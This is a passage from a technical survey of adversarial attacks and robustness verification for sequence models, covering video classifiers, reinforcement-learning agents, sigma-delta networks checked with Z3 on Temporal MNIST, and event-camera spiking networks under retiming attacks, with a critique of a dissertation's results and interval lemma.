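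Later sparse attacks chose the frames more carefully. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, searched for the most influential single frame and could also shift its pixels slightly. They replaced the norm with structural similarity, an index that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two images, because a slight rotation produces a large norm even though a viewer may hardly notice it. On UCF101, their attack fooled a recurrent classifier on 57.2% of videos, against 52.8% for Wei and colleagues' attack limited to one frame. Without the frame search it still fooled the classifier on 56.2%, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

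Results of one-frame attacks on similar networks can differ greatly with the set-up. Mu and colleagues found that Wei and colleagues' attack fooled I3D, a network whose filters extend over both space and time, on only 10.1% of videos. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used another one-frame attack that reduced the accuracy of a version of I3D to 0.4%. The datasets, attack procedures and size limits all differed, so neither figure alone indicates how vulnerable I3D is to a change in one frame.

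In more recent work, smaller changes still come with a lower success rate. The attack by Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, queries the classifier without access to its weights. Two learned programs choose which frames to change and where in each frame, and a final step removes every distortion the attack does not need. For one classifier on UCF101, a variant of the attack needed a mean change of 0.74 and fooled the classifier on 85% of videos, while the most successful earlier method needed 3.36 and fooled it on 96%.

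### Sharing a budget over time

If the steps share one budget, an attack needs a way to divide it among them. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues developed one in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) for agents that control simulated machines. They perturbed the agents' actions rather than their inputs, but the procedure applies to any sequence.

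The attack starts from a perturbation for each of the next H steps, which gradients provide and which may exceed the budget B. It then projects this sequence back into the budget at two levels:

1. Compute the norm of the perturbation at each step.
2. Project the list of H norms onto the budget, which gives every step its own share.
3. Shrink the perturbation at each step to its share without changing its direction.

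Suppose the norms at four steps are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the budget is 3. If the outer norm is a sum, the projection subtracts the same amount from every norm and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the new norms add up to 3. Here that amount is 1, and the new norms are 2, 1, 0 and 0. If the outer norm is Euclidean, the projection multiplies every norm by about 0.82, which gives about 2.4, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The outer sum again concentrates the change in a few steps. Lee and colleagues write the outer norm first in their appendix, while Wei and colleagues write the inner norm first, so the same mixed norm appears in the literature as both ℓ_{1,2} and ℓ_{2,1}.

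The attacker carries out only the first step of the plan, subtracts the amount used from B, and plans again for the remaining steps. Lee and colleagues compared this with a short-sighted attack that had a fixed budget of B/H at every step, which adds up to the same total. In a simulated Moon landing with B = 3 and H = 5, only the shared-budget attack clearly reduced the agent's reward. With B = 5, both attacks reduced the reward, but the shared-budget attack reduced it more. Its advantage shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks approached the maximum effect. Spreading the same budget over ten steps instead of five generally weakened the attacks.

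This comparison holds the total perturbation constant, so it is better evidence on timing than Wei and colleagues' table. It still doesn't isolate the effect of sharing that total across time steps, because the stronger attack also simulated the agent's future steps and the short-sighted one did not.

A shared budget lets the attacker use all of it at once. Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, which deals with networks of links that change over time, such as social networks, because software that monitors the rate of change would detect a sudden burst of false links. One remedy is to limit both the change at each step and the total. If the change to each frame in the 784-pixel example may have a Euclidean norm of at most 2.8, and these norms may add up to at most 14, the attacker can change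 five frames by 0.1 per pixel or all twenty by 0.025. The combined bound resembles a limit on the number of altered frames, but also allows weaker changes to more frames.

Sharma and colleagues instead tie the budget at each step to how much the clean input itself changes:

‖d_t‖ ≤ ε · ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

The first step has a separate limit. This rule hides a perturbation in moments when the input is already changing a lot, and it keeps the altered sequence's rate of change close to the original's. It would be far too strict for an image shown T times, because x_t − x_{t−1} is zero after the first frame, so the attacker could alter only that frame.

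### One perturbation for all frames, or a new one for each

A per-pixel limit does not specify whether the perturbation may differ from frame to frame. When a spiking network reads the same image repeatedly, an attacker can make full use of a separate gradient for each time step only if the perturbation varies.

Hwang and colleagues measured the difference on four video classifiers. They used 1,900 videos that all four classified correctly, taken from Kinetics-400, a dataset with 400 classes of human action. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 4/255. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

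| Network | Varying, optimised jointly | Varying, each frame optimised separately | Same in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 1.0% | 17.9% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 11.8% | 26.6% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 2.4% | 8.3% |

An attacker who must repeat one perturbation in every frame is clearly weaker, even with the same per-pixel budget. Most of the difference comes from being able to use a new perturbation for each frame. Optimising the frames jointly adds 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

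The effect of a perturbation that varies over time depends on its position in the clip. When Hwang and colleagues took single frames from the attacked videos and repeated each to fill a whole clip, I3D's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 61.1%, close to the 69.1% it reached on repeated clean frames. A repeated perturbation can still do a lot of damage if the attacker optimises it for repetition, as the last column of the table shows. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) describes an earlier attack that handles the dependence on position by training a short sequence of perturbations to work wherever the classifier's clip begins.

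Hwang and colleagues used this sensitivity in a defence that shuffles the frames before classification and combines the results of several shuffles. Under the ordinary iterated attack, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 94.1% for I3D, but only from 1.8% to 37.6% for X3D. I3D also kept an accuracy of 97.6% under an attack that took the shuffling into account. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who does not, so this attack was probably too weak to test the defence properly. An obvious alternative is a constant perturbation, because shuffling the frames does not change it.

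The results in *VCR-Bench* are much less favourable. Under an iterated attack with a limit of 8/255, average accuracy over the benchmark's models was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% without a defence. The limit was twice as large and the models were different, but Plinskiy and colleagues also adapted their attacks to the defences where they could.

Averaging over time has a similar effect to shuffling. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, add perturbations to people's own videos so that video generators cannot imitate them. The perturbation must still work if someone filters the video before using it. They measured how well a generator's encoder could reconstruct the protected video, on a decibel scale where a low value means that the perturbation worked. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, a perturbation that could vary freely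 between frames scored 6.5 on unfiltered video, and one that stayed similar from frame to frame scored 12.2. After three kinds of temporal filter, the free perturbation scored between 18.5 and 21.4, and the consistent one between 14.2 and 14.7.

So the free version was stronger on the original video but weaker on the filtered one. A single perturbation repeated in every frame was too weak from the start, so Huang and colleagues chose a cycle of nine similar frames. A threat model for sequences should therefore also specify whether anything processes the frames between the attacker and the network.

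### Flicker and limits on smoothness

A perturbation can stay within the limit in every frame and still be conspicuous when the video plays. If the attacker brightens all pixels by 0.1 in one frame and darkens them by 0.1 in the next, every frame stays within a limit of 0.1, but the brightness of the whole picture jumps by 0.2 between frames.

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, studied attacks of roughly this kind. They add a single colour offset to all pixels of a frame and choose a new offset for the next frame, so the attacker has just three numbers per frame. They describe the perturbation by two averages, here for offsets d_t with three colour values each:

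thickness = (|d_1| + ... + |d_T|) / 3T

roughness = (|d_2 − d_1| + ... + |d_T − d_{T−1}| + |d_1 − d_T|) / 3T

The bars denote the sum of the three absolute values, and the results are percentages of the full brightness range. Limiting thickness is another way to bound the total change, while roughness measures flicker. Pony and colleagues attacked one video twice. The first attack minimised thickness, giving a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. The second minimised changes over time, giving a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They judged the second perturbation less noticeable, although it was two and a half times as thick. They used only one video, chosen because it was hard to attack, but the comparison is enough to show that a smaller norm does not guarantee a less visible change.

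Wei and colleagues expected sparse perturbations, which change only a few frames, to be harder to notice. Pony and colleagues disagree here too, and consider them unnatural and easier to detect. Both groups may be right about their own attacks, because a faint pattern in one frame can go unnoticed, while a colour offset in one frame looks like a flash.

A direct reply to flicker is to limit how fast the perturbation may change. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add such a limit to the usual per-step bound:

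‖d_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖d_{t+1} − d_t‖ ≤ η

Two perturbations of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the second condition has no effect once η reaches 2ε. Setting η = 0 forces the attacker to use the same perturbation at every step. Varying η from 0 to 2ε therefore covers the whole range between the constant and the varying attacks that Hwang and colleagues compared. In most of their experiments with simulated robots, Liang and colleagues set η to ε/5, so a switch from +ε to −ε takes ten steps. This setting also rules out strong one-frame attacks, because the attacker has to change at least nine frames to reach the full ε in the middle of an otherwise clean sequence.

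Liang and colleagues argue that the extra limit need not weaken an attacker and may even help, because a steady push in one direction is hard for a robot to counter and the attacker has fewer options to search. It is plausible that the limit need not weaken the attacker. In the one-value network above, the best per-step attack uses the same change at every step, so a limit on smoothness does not rule it out. But every attack allowed under the extra limit is also allowed without it, so the limit cannot make the best possible attack stronger. Where the limit helped, the search without it must have missed a stronger attack. In Hwang and colleagues' results for video classifiers, the extreme case η = 0 weakens the attacker considerably.

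*TCRL* (2026), which trains agents to withstand such attacks, makes the second limit depend on the size of the perturbation at the previous step.

Recent papers on video attacks more often measure consistency over time than limit it. *FeatureFool* (2025) reports a flicker index, which measures the differences that remain between successive frames after accounting for motion. From the weakest to the strongest setting of the attack on one classifier, the success rate rose from 29% to 95%, the flicker index rose from 2.0 to 10.6, and structural similarity, averaged over single frames, fell from 0.92 to 0.39. At the strongest setting, a frame-by-frame check would therefore also have revealed the attack. *CAVALRY-V* (2025), an attack on language models that answer questions about videos, uses a score for how closely the perturbation follows the motion in the video.

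The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) pushes apart the features that a network computes for neighbouring frames, on the hypothesis that this disruption will carry over to other models. A smoothness limit on pixels would restrict this attack but might not prevent it, because small differences between pixels can produce large differences between features.

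## Limiting how many frames may change, and the Temporal MNIST test

A camera may occasionally lose or garble a frame. The size limits in the previous section describe this fault poorly, because the affected frames change a lot and the others not at all. A frame-count bound describes it directly by limiting how many frames may change. Das and the dissertation's supervisors, Ansuman Banerjee and Swarup Kumar Mohalik, used such a bound to define robustness for sigma-delta networks and tested the definition on sequences of handwritten digits.

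### Three limits at once

The definition has three budgets, here called k, m and ε (Das writes Δ, δ and ε):

- The perturbation may change at most k of the T frames.
- In each of these frames, it may change at most m of the n values.
- It may change each of these values by at most ε.

The network gives every frame a label, and the most frequent label is its answer for the sequence. It is robust if no allowed perturbation makes another label more frequent than the original answer.

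Two definitions from earlier sections are special cases with m = n. When k = 1, the attacker may change one whole frame, which gives per-frame robustness. When k = T, the attacker may change every value in every frame by ε, which is the usual per-step bound.

The three budgets also limit the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence to ε · √(k · m), because at most k · m values change, each by at most ε. In the earlier example with 20 frames of 784 pixels, turning 78 black pixels white in each of two frames gives a norm of 12.5. Brightening every pixel of all 20 frames by 0.1 gives the same norm, although the two videos look very different.

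Wei and colleagues also limited the number of altered frames, but in their experiment they fixed these frames in advance. Under Das's definition, the attacker chooses the frames and may alter different pixels in each.

Das justifies the definition by arguing that, in most applications, a faulty sensor produces sequences with missing or surplus pixel values in some frames. A certificate against the worst choice of frames and pixels also covers accidental faults within the same budget. A counterexample is harder to interpret because it may require a combination of pixels that a faulty camera would almost never produce.

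Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, make a similar case for video networks whose filters extend over space and time. They object that norm limits assume noise in every frame, and consider attacks on a subset of frames or on patches in consecutive frames. A norm limit allows noise in every frame but does not require it, so a certificate under a per-step bound also covers a sequence with one bad frame. But the bound would have to be as large as the change to that frame, and a useful classifier cannot withstand such large changes in all frames at once.

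### Turning the definition into a question for a solver

Das checks the definition with Z3, a program from Microsoft Research. Given a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, Z3 tries to find values that satisfy all of them or to prove that no such values exist. The list here describes a successful attack, so a proof that it has no solution is a certificate of robustness. Building the list takes five steps:

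1. Describe the network. Each unit has variables for its value, its rounded value r_t, the change r_t − r_{t−1} that it sends, and its running sum. All start at zero. At every step, the sum grows by the weighted changes from the previous layer plus a constant b, the bias. The unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.
2. Describe the attack. One condition counts the frames that differ from the original, another counts the altered values in each frame, and a third limits each change to ε.
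3. Give each frame the label of the class with the highest score.
4. State the property to be checked, namely that the original answer occurs at least as often as any other label.
5. Ask for values that satisfy steps 1 to 3 and violate step 4.

If Z3 finds such values, they include an altered sequence that changes the answer. If it runs out of time, we don't know whether such a sequence exists. The search can take a long time because a window of eight MNIST images has 6,272 input values, each of which the attacker may alter.

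Step 4 counts a tie as robust. If two frames vote for the original answer and two for another label, the property still holds.

The formula printed in the dissertation negates steps 3 and 4 together. Z3 could then satisfy it without any attack by giving one frame a label other than its highest-scoring class, so no sequence would count as robust. Since the experiments produced hundreds of robust results, the code presumably negates only step 4.

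### Sequences of similar digits

MNIST consists of separate images, so Das had to construct the sequences. The procedure starts with a pool of 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and picks one at random as the first frame. It replaces this image in the pool with another image of the same digit. The next frame is the pool image with the smallest sum of absolute pixel differences from the current one. These steps repeat until the sequence has T frames. The sequence is labeled with its most frequent digit.

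The closest image may show a different digit, so a sequence of 4s can drift into 9s. Suppose a sequence has five 4s and three 9s, and a perfect classifier labels all eight correctly. If an attacker makes two of the 4s look like 9s, the majority label changes from "4" to "9", by five to three. The classifier would then fail the robustness test because the sequence was so mixed, even if those two frames had to change beyond recognition.

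O'Connor and Welling had introduced the name Temporal MNIST for a simpler dataset. They rearranged all of MNIST into one long series by repeatedly choosing from a buffer the image closest to the previous one and replacing it with a new image. Each image kept its own label, and there was no vote. They wanted to measure how much computation a sigma-delta network saves. In one setting, operations per image fell from 245,000 on ordinary MNIST to 110,000 on the rearranged version.

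*Temporally Efficient Deep Learning with Spikes* (2017) describes another rearrangement of MNIST, based on Euclidean distance. Training a network that communicates by pulses took 15 trillion operations on this version and 32 trillion on ordinary MNIST. The network scored 97.99% on the test images, compared with 98.28% for a conventional network. Neither of these earlier datasets was a test of robustness.

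### Each vote depends on one frame

The network in Das's digit experiments has no sending threshold and carries no unsent remainder from step to step. The changes therefore cancel, as in the idealised network described earlier, but the bias adds up. For one layer with weights W and biases b, the running sum is

S_t = S_{t−1} + W · (r_t − r_{t−1}) + b

where r_0 and S_0 are zero. Substituting the same formula for S_{t−1}, then for S_{t−2}, and so on gives

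S_t = W · (r_t − r_{t−1} + r_{t−1} − ... + r_1 − r_0) + t · b = W · r_t + t · b

The first layer's output at step t therefore depends only on frame t and the number t. The changes cancel in the same way in each later layer, so the final scores also depend only on these two things. The label at step t is the one an ordinary network with rounding would give frame t alone if the network's biases were t times as large.

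O'Connor and Welling add the bias only once, at the beginning, so their sum is W · r_t + b and the step number has no effect. Their measurements agree with the derivation. In the setting with 245,000 and 110,000 operations, the test error was 2.39% on both versions of MNIST. Reordering the images changed the amount of computation but not the labels.

Adding the bias at every step can distort later votes. Suppose the image gives the correct class a lead of 3, while the biases favour another class by 0.5 per step. The lead falls to 2.5 at step 1 and disappears at step 6, after which the other class is ahead. By step 32, the biases would far outweigh the image. This evidently does not happen in Das's trained networks, because the network for 32-frame windows reaches 94.77% accuracy, which would be impossible if most votes did not depend on the image.

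An attacker who changes one frame can therefore change only one vote. If a sigma-delta network of this kind voted over 40 frames, changing one frame could overturn its answer only if that answer led by at most one vote. In Wei and colleagues' recurrent networks, by contrast, altering one frame of 40 was usually enough to change the answer.

The cancellation also shows which faults the definition leaves out. If a frame goes missing before the network computes the changes, one vote suffers. If instead the message with the change at step s goes missing inside the network, every later sum lacks that change:

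S_t = W · (r_t − (r_s − r_{s−1})) + t · b for t ≥ s

Losing the first message leaves W · (r_t − r_1) + t · b. Since successive images are similar, little of the digit remains, and all votes may be wrong. Expressed as an input perturbation, losing the message at step s changes every frame from s onwards, so a limit of k = 1 would allow it only if s is the last step.

In a later chapter, Das adds thresholds, so that units hold back small changes and add them to the next one. Ignoring biases, the sum is then W · (x_t − e_t), where e_t is the part not yet sent and none of its entries exceeds the threshold. This restores a little memory, because earlier frames can affect the present output, though only through e_t. Das develops this version for PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, but reports no robustness results for it.

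### Dropping whole frames

Das trained a separate network for each window length. Accuracy was 92.32% for 4 frames, 92.71% for 8, 93.85% for 16 and 94.77% for 32. Z3 ran for up to one hour on each of ten sequences for every budget setting.

In the first experiment, Das dropped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frames by setting all their pixels to zero. The table gives k, the number of dropped frames after ordinary rounding, and the number of sequences, out of ten, for which Z3 found a counterexample. All other sequences were robust, except where the table lists timeouts.

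| Window | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | k = 0: none | k = 1: 6 | k = 1: 6 | k = 2: 7 |
| 8 | k = 1: none | k = 2: none | k = 2: none | k = 3: 4 |
| 16 | k = 2: none | k = 3: none | k = 5: none | k = 6: 4 |
| 32 | k = 3: none | k = 6: none | k = 10: 2, with 8 timeouts | k = 13: 2, with 8 timeouts |

For a window of four frames, a 10% limit apparently allows no frames to change, so the ten robust results in that setting are trivial. The dissertation does not list the whole numbers of frames, but its results fit ordinary rounding, which turns both 20% and 30% into one frame. Those two settings produced the same number of failures in almost the same time. Always rounding up or always rounding down would make 10% and 20% the same setting, but 10% produced no failures and 20% produced six.

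Because each frame has one vote, simple arithmetic limits what any attack can do. Let v be the number of clean votes for the answer and r the number for its strongest rival. Changing k frames can take at most k votes from the answer and give at most k to the rival. The answer can therefore change only if r + k > v − k, that is, if

v − r < 2k

If all T clean votes agree, the attacker has to change more than half of the frames. None of the sixteen settings in the table allows that, so the sequence passes all of them even if a tiny perturbation would flip the label of any frame. The robust results are therefore weak evidence that the network itself resists perturbations.

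The same property makes Z3 unnecessary for this experiment. One can label each frame twice, once as it is and once as a black image in the same position, and then, for each rival label, replace the k frames whose replacement most helps that label. For a window of 32 frames, this takes 64 passes through the network and gives an exact answer, whereas the combined search over all frames timed out on most sequences at 30% and 40%.

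### Whether longer windows help

Das concludes that sigma-delta networks become more robust as the window grows and suggests that temporal dependencies stabilise the answer. Nothing these networks carry from one frame to the next could have this effect, but a longer window can still help by providing more votes.

When the number of altered frames, k, stayed the same, fewer sequences failed with longer windows. With k = 3, four of ten sequences failed at window 8 and none at windows 16 and 32. With k = 6, four failed at window 16 and none at window 32. This is expected, since the answer usually leads by more votes when more frames vote.

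When the attacker may change a fixed share of the frames, the longer window's advantage largely disappears. At 37.5% (3 of 8 frames or 6 of 16), four sequences failed at each window length. At 31.25% (5 of 16 frames or 10 of 32), the longer window did worse. All ten sequences were robust at window 16, but at window 32 Z3 found two failures and could not settle the other eight.

Das's claim is about the number of adversarial examples found. That number is low at window 32 partly because most runs at 30% and 40% timed out. Z3 did not prove any sequence robust in either setting. The separate networks and the small number of sequences make the comparison even less certain.

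### Six failures in ten at window 4

The results for the shortest window are hard to explain. Dropping one of four frames changed the answer in six of ten sequences. The inequality above allows this only if the answer led by at most one vote, so it had at most two of the four clean votes in each of those six sequences.

A network can be right with two votes if the other two are split between different labels, so the reported accuracy of 92.32% doesn't rule this out. But it would be surprising if most sequences were that close. At window 8, where the accuracy was nearly the same, dropping two frames overturned none of the ten answers, although two frames can overturn a lead of up to three votes.

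Mixed digits could split the clean votes, but the problem should then extend beyond window 4, because longer sequences have more chances to drift from one digit to another. Growing biases would also do more damage at later steps. If the code removed a change message instead of the frame, one loss could spoil several votes, but this should also have caused failures at window 8.

The failures would be somewhat easier to explain if the code counted a tie as a failure, contrary to the printed condition. One altered frame could then turn a three-to-one vote into a tie. This would require six sequences with at least one dissenting vote, which is more plausible than six with at least two. There is no direct evidence for this explanation either, and the failures remain unexplained. The dissertation does not report the four clean labels of each sequence, which would show whether the votes were that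 close.

### Changing only part of a frame

In the second experiment, Das set only 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the pixels in the chosen frames to zero. The results cover windows of 4 and 8 frames, with the same four percentages of frames as before. Of 320 runs with the faster version of the solver conditions, 313 ended in a proof of robustness, five in a counterexample and two in a timeout. All five counterexamples occurred with 40% of the frames and at least 20% of the pixels. Forty of the robust results are trivial because 10% of four frames again rounds to zero.

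These results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment. On average, only about a fifth of the pixels in an MNIST image are not black, so an attacker who can blank a quarter of the pixels can often erase the digit and produce the same black frame as in the first experiment. Yet with one altered frame at window 4, blanking a quarter of the pixels caused no failures in ten sequences, while dropping the whole frame caused six.

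The two experiments may have used different sequences, though chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference. Or the first experiment may have allowed replacements other than black frames. Das describes the dropped frames as all zeros but also sets m and ε to 100%, which under the definition lets the attacker replace a frame with any image. That could explain the difference between the experiments, but not the six failures, because a replaced frame still counts for only one vote.

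The third experiment also limited the size of each change. Das altered 10% or 20% of the frames and between 10% and 25% of the pixels in those frames, and capped the change to each pixel at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. At window sizes 16 and 32, every run timed out. At sizes 4 and 8, the faster version proved robustness in 627 of 640 runs, found three counterexamples and timed out ten times.

A quarter of these 640 runs are again trivial. With a window of 4 and a limit of 10% of the frames, the average solving time stayed between 220.8 and 221.7 seconds across all sixteen combinations of the other two budgets. This is expected if the limit allows no frame to change, since the other budgets then have no effect.

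All three counterexamples came from window 4, with a quarter of the pixels altered in one frame. Two appeared when each pixel could change by 30%, and one when the limit was 40%. At 40%, nine runs timed out, so the lower count doesn't mean the attack became weaker.

In the second experiment, the same number of frames and pixels with ε = 100% produced no counterexample. Every change allowed at 30% is also allowed at 100%, so a sequence that fails at 30% must also fail at 100%. Either the sequences differed, or the second experiment allowed only blanking while the third let an attacker brighten pixels. The three experiments are therefore not a series in which the attacker becomes steadily weaker.

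The scale of the pixels also affects what the third experiment measured. If values run from 0 to 1, the network first rounds them to 0 or 1, and a change of up to 0.4 has no effect on a pixel that is fully black or white, so the attacker could use only the grey pixels. If values run from 0 to 255, rounding has almost no effect. In the definition, ε is an integer, which suggests the larger scale, but in the experiments it appears only as a percentage.

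### The interval lemma

To narrow Z3's search, Das adds a lower and an upper limit on every running sum. The dissertation's lemma states that if all inputs to a unit lie between α and β, then

α · (w_1 + ... + w_n) + t · b ≤ S_t ≤ β · (w_1 + ... + w_n) + t · b

where w_1 to w_n are the unit's incoming weights. This holds if none of the weights is negative, but it can fail otherwise. Take the unit with weights 2, 5 and −3 from Das's own worked example, with inputs between 0 and 3 and no bias. According to the lemma, the sum lies between 0 and 12. But the input (3, 3, 0) gives 21, and the input (0, 0, 3) gives −9.

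The first step of the proof is wrong because it multiplies α ≤ x ≤ β by each weight without reversing the inequality for negative weights. A correct lower limit uses α for positive weights and β for negative weights, and a correct upper limit does the opposite. In the example, these limits are −9 and 21. The correct version follows from S_t = W · r_t + t · b, provided α and β also enclose the rounded inputs.

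An incorrect limit that excludes possible sums can invalidate a certificate. Z3 searches only among values that satisfy every condition, so it can miss a real counterexample and make the network appear robust. Such a limit cannot create a false counterexample, because any solution must still satisfy the correct description of the network.

Under the printed lemma, a unit's lower limit exceeds its upper limit if its weights add up to a negative number and β is larger than α. No input can satisfy both limits, so Z3 would report every sequence as robust. A trained network very probably contains such units, yet the runs with interval limits found counterexamples, so the code probably used correct limits. In the dissertation's chapter on PilotNet, Das uses the correct method, which separates positive and negative weights.

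Comparing runs with and without the limits supports the same conclusion. In every setting where both versions settled all ten sequences, they found the same numbers of robust and non-robust sequences. Where some runs timed out, the version with limits settled at least as many sequences and found at least as many counterexamples as the version without them.

The limits sped up Z3 only modestly. On average, it ran up to 3.5 times as fast, and in many settings the limits made almost no difference. In the first experiment, the speed-up was largest at window 4 and never exceeded 1.7 times at windows 8, 16 and 32, although Das reports that the advantage grows with the window. These averages exclude runs that timed out, so at window 32 with 30% or 40% of the frames dropped, they cover at most two sequences per setting.

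## Moving events in time without changing them

Das's test changes what a frame contains. With an event camera, every event can be genuine but land in the wrong time bin. When inputs are zeros and ones, no per-step limit on values can allow these timing errors without also allowing other errors. A total bound counts a moved event as two full changes, the same as two deleted events, whether the event moves by one bin or nine. A definition for timing errors therefore has to limit the movement of events directly.

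### The retiming threat model

Yu and colleagues define such a threat model for spiking networks that read binned events. They use the term "event line" for all events of one sign recorded at one pixel. For each event, the attacker chooses an integer δ and moves it from time step s to s + δ. Each event must stay within the recording and keep its line and size, and no two events on a line may end up in the same step.

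The number of events on each line therefore never changes. If each time step holds a zero or a one, a line with k events in T steps has T! / (k! · (T − k)!) possible arrangements. For ten steps, that is 252 if the line has five events and 10 if it has one. A line that is silent throughout or active in every step has only one arrangement, so the attacker cannot change that pixel.

Three budgets limit the shifts:

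- Largest shift: no event moves by more than ε steps.
- Summed shift: the distances moved by all events add up to at most ε.
- Number moved: at most ε events move, however far.

Suppose a line has events at steps 2, 5 and 8, and the attacker moves them to 3, 5 and 10. The largest shift is 2, the summed shift is 3, and two events have moved. The summed shift is always at least the number of events moved and at most that number times the largest shift.

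Yu and colleagues argue that the model is realistic because event cameras have timestamp noise and readout delays. But their experiments use ten bins per recording. If a recording lasts one second, each bin covers a tenth of a second, while the sensor's timestamps are precise to about a microsecond. Ordinary jitter can move an event across a bin boundary if it is already very close, but it would not move most events into a neighbouring bin.

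### How the attack searches

There are far too many arrangements to try them all, and a whole-number shift has no gradient. The attack therefore works with probabilities and repeats four steps:

1. Give each event a score for every step it could move to, and convert the scores into probabilities.
2. Build a blurred input in which each event is spread over the steps in proportion to these probabilities.
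3. Build a valid input. Sort all possible moves by probability and carry them out in that order, skipping any move into an occupied step, until the budget runs out.
4. Run the network on the valid input, but compute the gradient as if the input had been the blurred one, and use it to adjust the scores.

Two penalties discourage probabilities that would overfill a step or exceed the budget. Running the network on the valid input matters. When Yu and colleagues also used the blurred input to run the network, the success rate in one setting fell from 98.5% to 84.3%.

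The search can miss successful attacks because it goes through the sorted list only once and does not return to a move that was blocked at first but became possible later. There is also direct evidence of misses on one network, which kept 40.6% accuracy when each event could move by one step and 43.4% when each could move by three. Every attack allowed in the first case is also allowed in the second, so a perfect search would not have left accuracy higher with the larger budget.

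### Results on three event datasets

The tests used N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS, which are event versions of image datasets, and DVS-Gesture, a set of recordings of 11 hand and arm gestures. The attacker knew all the network's weights. For inputs of zeros and ones, the table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack made the network misclassify. Cells with two figures show results for the smallest and largest budgets tested. The summed-shift budgets were 500 and 1,000 steps on N-MNIST and 2,000 and 8,000 on the other two datasets. The budgets for events moved were 200 and 400 on N-MNIST and 1,000 and 4,000 on the others.

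| Dataset and spiking network | Each event up to 1 step | Summed shift | Events moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, ConvNet | 100% | 58.9%, 100% | 13.0%, 98.5% |
| N-MNIST, ResNet18 | 100% | 69.2%, 100% | 78.9%, 100% |
| N-MNIST, VGGSNN | 98.9% | 26.4%, 94.7% | 18.3%, 99.8% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet18 | 98.9% | 52.6%, 99.6% | 27.7%, 98.5% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 96.4% | 53.3%, 98.5% | 55.8%, 98.9% |
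| DVS-Gesture, SpikingResformer | 92.1% | 64.4%, 98.4% | 43.8%, 99.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet18 | 100% | 51.0%, 97.0% | 26.0%, 80.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, VGGSNN | 100% | 47.0%, 98.0% | 25.0%, 73.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, SpikingResformer | 100% | 84.0%, 100% | 52.0%, 100% |

The one-step limit is very loose because it applies to each event separately. On DVS-Gesture, 4,000 events are 2.45% of a recording, so a recording has about 163,000 events, and the one-step limit lets the attacker move nearly all of them. The last column is stronger evidence that the networks are fragile, although on N-MNIST 400 events are 14.2% of the recording.

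Networks that read event counts usually resisted the attack better than those that read zeros and ones. With a summed shift of 8,000 on DVS-Gesture, the attack's success rate against ResNet18 was 65.4% with counts and 99.6% with zeros and ones. Yu and colleagues explain that counts change more smoothly over time, so the same shift disturbs the network less. They call the advantage consistent, but with 200 moves on N-MNIST, the attack succeeded more often against the ResNet18 that read counts (86.1%) than against the one that read zeros and ones (78.9%). A move also means something different for counts, because the published procedure shifts a bin's whole count as one block.

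The success of an attack also depends on the width of the bins. When Yu and colleagues divided the gesture recordings into 40 bins instead of 10, the success rate of attacks using 4,000 moves against VGGSNN fell from 98.9% to 13.3%. Narrower bins spread the events over more entries, so 4,000 moves affect a smaller part of the input. Budgets counted in steps or moves are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same bins.

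Yu and colleagues also compared their retiming attack with SpikeFool and PDSG-SDA, which add and delete events. They set the same numerical limit for all three, but it applied to events moved for retiming and to entries changed for the other two. Moving an event changes two entries, so retiming could change twice as many. It is fairer to compare 2,000 moves with 4,000 changed entries. In that comparison, retiming succeeded on 87.2% of DVS-Gesture inputs against VGGSNN and PDSG-SDA on 85.0%, but against ResNet18 the figures were 67.9% and 91.2%. On CIFAR10-DVS they were 42% and 100%. Retiming alone can succeed on many inputs, but it was usually the weaker attack when the number of changed entries was equal.

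Conventional networks are also vulnerable to retiming. In one N-MNIST experiment, Yu and colleagues optimised the attack jointly over three spiking networks and three conventional ones. With a summed shift of 500, it succeeded on 28% to 51% of inputs for the spiking networks and 93% to 97% for the conventional ones. They nevertheless conclude that retiming exploits spiking networks more effectively. A test that applied all three budgets at once gives this some support, since two of the three conventional networks were more robust than any spiking one.

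### Defences against retiming

Yu and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. For VGGSNN on gesture recordings represented as zeros and ones, clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to between 23% and 48%, and accuracy under attack stayed below 28% at every budget.

The results were better with event counts. The table compares the ordinary network with one trained against a summed shift of 8,000. The figures for the ordinary network follow from its clean accuracy and the attack's success rates.

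| Attack budget | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| Summed shift 2,000 | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Summed shift 4,000 | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| Summed shift 8,000 | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 events moved | 74.3% | 68.4% |
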